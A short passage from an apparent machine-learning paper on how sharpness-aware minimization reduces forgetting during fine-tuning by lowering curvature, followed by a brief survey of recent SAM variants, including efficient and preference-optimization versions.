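Measurements on the small models support the idea that SAM reduces forgetting by lowering curvature. SAM lowered the curvature along the fine-tuning update. The formula above usually overestimated the rise in loss, so it worked as a rough upper limit, though it was less accurate after longer pre-training and for large fine-tuning steps. Higher peak step sizes with ordinary AdamW also lowered this curvature and reduced forgetting, even when they made the pre-training loss worse. A larger step size may therefore provide some of SAM's benefit without computing a second gradient.

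Other recent variants of SAM are designed to be more efficient or to suit particular tasks. Ratchatorn and Tanaka (2026), in *EMASAM*, use a running average to help choose the uphill direction, which removes the extra backward pass. They report better results than standard SAM on several architectures and datasets. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) aims to make fine-tuning more efficient, and *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts SAM to a method that trains language models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.
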